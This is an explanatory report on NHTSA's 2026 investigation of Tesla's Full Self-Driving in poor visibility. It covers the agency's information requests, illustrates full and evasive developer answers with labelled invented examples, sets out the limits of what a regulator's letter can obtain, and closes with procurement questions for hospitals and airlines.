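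### Comparing public claims with tested capability

Request 12 lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. For each one, NHTSA asks whether it accurately describes what Tesla designed the system to do and what the system has demonstrated in tests or on the road, whether it implies more automation than the car has, and whether Tesla has corrected it or plans to.

Investigators need to ask separately what the system was designed to do and what it has been shown to do, for the same reason that they need to distinguish an operational design domain from validated limits. Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The statement could be accurate in the sense that the software may well stay switched on in all those conditions. To find out whether it also works in them, an investigator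 would compare the statement with the lists in request 7, the distances in request 8 and the error counts in request 15. The claim is unsupported if the design covers fog but no test does, and it omits a limitation the developer knew about if the tests show that fog halves the detection distance.

Accurate statements can also mislead. Tesla's website says that FSD "Drives for You", with a footnote in smaller print about active supervision. Another post claims that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare, because Tesla's fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. The mileage may be right, but it only shows that the fleet encounters many rare scenarios, not how many of them FSD handled safely.

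Requests 18 and 19 require Tesla to list every way it tells customers about FSD's limits in poor visibility, and to assess how well customers' expectations match what the system can do. Tesla could answer the first with a manual, but the second calls for evidence about drivers, such as a survey in which owners look at a foggy road and predict whether the car will warn them. Request 21 covers studies of how fast drivers respond, including how the researchers recruited the drivers. Recruitment matters because a company's own engineers would probably take over sooner than ordinary buyers.

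NHTSA had already raised this conflict with Tesla. In a message in the case file, NHTSA worried that a feature might promote FSD to drowsy or impaired drivers, although Tesla's manuals require an attentive driver at all times.

### A full answer and an evasive one

Suppose an investigator asks the developer of an imaginary Level 2 car the main parts of request 7: which kinds of poor visibility the system recognises, how long it takes to recognise them and warn the driver, and which kinds it cannot recognise. The two answers and the follow-up below are invented and unrelated to Tesla's real answers.

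A full answer (invented):

> Software version 4.2 should recognise fog when visibility falls below 150 m. In 212 approaches to artificial fog on a test track, it recognised the fog 203 times. In those 203 approaches, recognition took a median of 3.1 seconds after the fog came into view, and more than 6.8 seconds in one approach in 20. The alert followed 0.4 seconds later, and the system switched off 5 seconds after the alert. The software cannot reliably recognise airborne dust, and missed 31 of 40 examples in test report T-118, dated 9 February 2026. We have not tested smoke.

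The developer's answer is useful to the investigator. At 108 km/h, the car travels 216 m in the 7.2 seconds that the slower alerts take, and another 81 m before a driver with an average response time starts to steer or brake. A driver who takes eight seconds will still be reacting three seconds after the system has switched off. In about 4 per cent of approaches, there was no recognition. Dust has been a known limitation since 9 February 2026 at the latest, and smoke is outside the validated limits. Although the answer is embarrassing, it protects the developer from the suspicion of hiding something worse.

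An evasive answer (invented):

> The system continuously monitors its cameras and alerts the driver when appropriate. We have validated it over millions of miles in a wide range of weather. Response times depend on many factors. The driver must supervise the system at all times.

All four sentences may be true, but "when appropriate" doesn't specify a condition, and millions of miles may include very little fog. If response times depend on many factors, the developer could have listed times for each. The driver's duty to supervise is relevant to the case but has nothing to do with how long the monitor takes to respond.

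The follow-up question (invented):

> For software version 4.2, list every test in which visibility was below 150 m. For each test, give the measured visibility and the times when the fog came into view, the system recognised it and the alert began. Write "none" for any recognition or alert that did not happen. If you have no such tests, say so, and name the person who searched for them.

The developer's reply will give the investigator either measurements or a signed statement that nobody made any, and both are informative. Asking for every test also prevents the developer from giving the average time for the successful tests without mentioning the failures.

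### What a letter cannot obtain

A developer can only hand over evidence that someone recorded. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting over part of the period. The true number of relevant crashes may therefore exceed nine by an unknown amount.

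Mileage has a similar gap. Request 2 covers monthly mileage in each driving mode but not in each kind of weather, so the answer won't be enough to calculate a crash rate in fog. Tesla could estimate mileage in fog from the monitor's own log, but the log would omit any fog that the monitor failed to detect. Matching the cars' positions with weather records would be better, though it would miss a brief dust cloud or a low sun between two buildings.

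Much of the information NHTSA does obtain is not public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked the agency to keep the marked parts of the company's first response confidential "in perpetuity". It argued that competitors could use Tesla's explanations of how FSD works in reduced visibility and its analysis of the system's effectiveness, and that others might use them to smear its brand. A year later, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) made a similar case for data on 22 reported incidents. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) says that another response, from July 2025, has no public version. Some of Tesla's concerns are reasonable, but outsiders are left with NHTSA's questions and can't read the answers.

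Legal privilege goes further and keeps a document from NHTSA as well. If Tesla claims privilege, it has to list the document, its date, its author and the grounds for withholding it. If Tesla fails to answer a request, NHTSA can seek a court order or a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, which is about $10 million a year for a single violation.

The letter also cannot replace an independent test, because even complete and honest answers would describe tests for which Tesla chose the fog, roads and labels. NHTSA's own tests of Autopilot after the 2023 recall show that a regulator can learn a lot by trying the product. Here, NHTSA could drive cars with the old and new versions of the monitor towards a dummy vehicle in artificial fog and record when each version alerts the driver.

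### Tesla's position and the state of the case

According to FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, Tesla says FSD handles most driving tasks but requires drivers to pay attention and intervene when necessary. This is a serious argument for a Level 2 system, since a driver can often detect fog as well as any monitor can. It is weaker if the driver reasonably expects a warning and none comes. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for intervening. The argument also would not apply to the driverless service that Tesla has announced it is developing from FSD. NHTSA has written to Tesla separately about that service.

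Tesla has also analysed the nine crashes and concluded that the updated monitor "may have affected" three of the crashes if the cars had had it. This could mean that an alert would have come early enough to prevent a crash, or only that it would have come slightly earlier. For the other six, Tesla may have found no benefit or lacked the data to tell. NHTSA could ask Tesla to replay the recorded images from all nine crashes through both versions of the monitor and report when each version first gives an alert.

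Tesla's wider defence of FSD relies on collision rates. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), the company reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, about 2.1 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features on, and an estimated 699,000 for the US average. Critics object that the US average mixes different definitions of a crash and different kinds of driving. The comparison with other Teslas is fairer and still favours FSD by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.7, although drivers choose when to switch FSD on.

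However, those rates are of little use for judging how FSD performs in poor visibility. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of FSD's miles were in fog, dust or glare, and that collisions per mile were ten times as frequent in those conditions as elsewhere. The overall collision rate would be only 4.5 per cent higher than if visibility made no difference. FSD could therefore be safer than manual driving on average and still have the defect that NHTSA alleges.

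Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. A week before, Tesla asked for more time to locate and compile material, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the 24 requests to 23 September. Those eight include the requests about "Radar Saves Us", regressions, individual crashes, tests and design changes, so the extension applies to much of the internal evidence. As of early October 2026, no known public document contains Tesla's answers, and the case has led to no known recall, closure or defect finding.

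### Questions for a hospital or an aircraft operator

A hospital or an airline cannot compel a developer to answer, but it can ask before it signs a contract and include the answers in it. The questions below adapt NHTSA's approach to a program that detects bleeding in the brain and to a camera system that finds the runway during landing.

| Subject | Hospital | Aircraft operator |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Which scanners, patients and kinds of bleeding are outside the tested limits, and which of these can the software not recognise? | Which weather, light and runway markings shorten its range, and which of these can it not recognise? |
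| Performance | On scanners like ours, how many bleeds did it miss, and out of how many? | At what distance does it find the runway in 99 per cent of approaches, in clear air, haze, rain and low sun? |
| Warnings | What does the radiologist see when the software cannot assess a scan? | In the slowest test, how long before the crew had to decide whether to land did the alert come? |
| Changes | Who chose the alert threshold, and which cases did the last update make worse? | Which alerts have you softened or removed, and what tests did you run first? |
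| Claims | Which test report supports each claim in the sales brochure? | Which test report supports each claim in the pilots' training material? |
| Records | After a missed bleed, can we obtain the image, the score and the software version, and for how long? | After an incident, who can read the recorded images without your help? |
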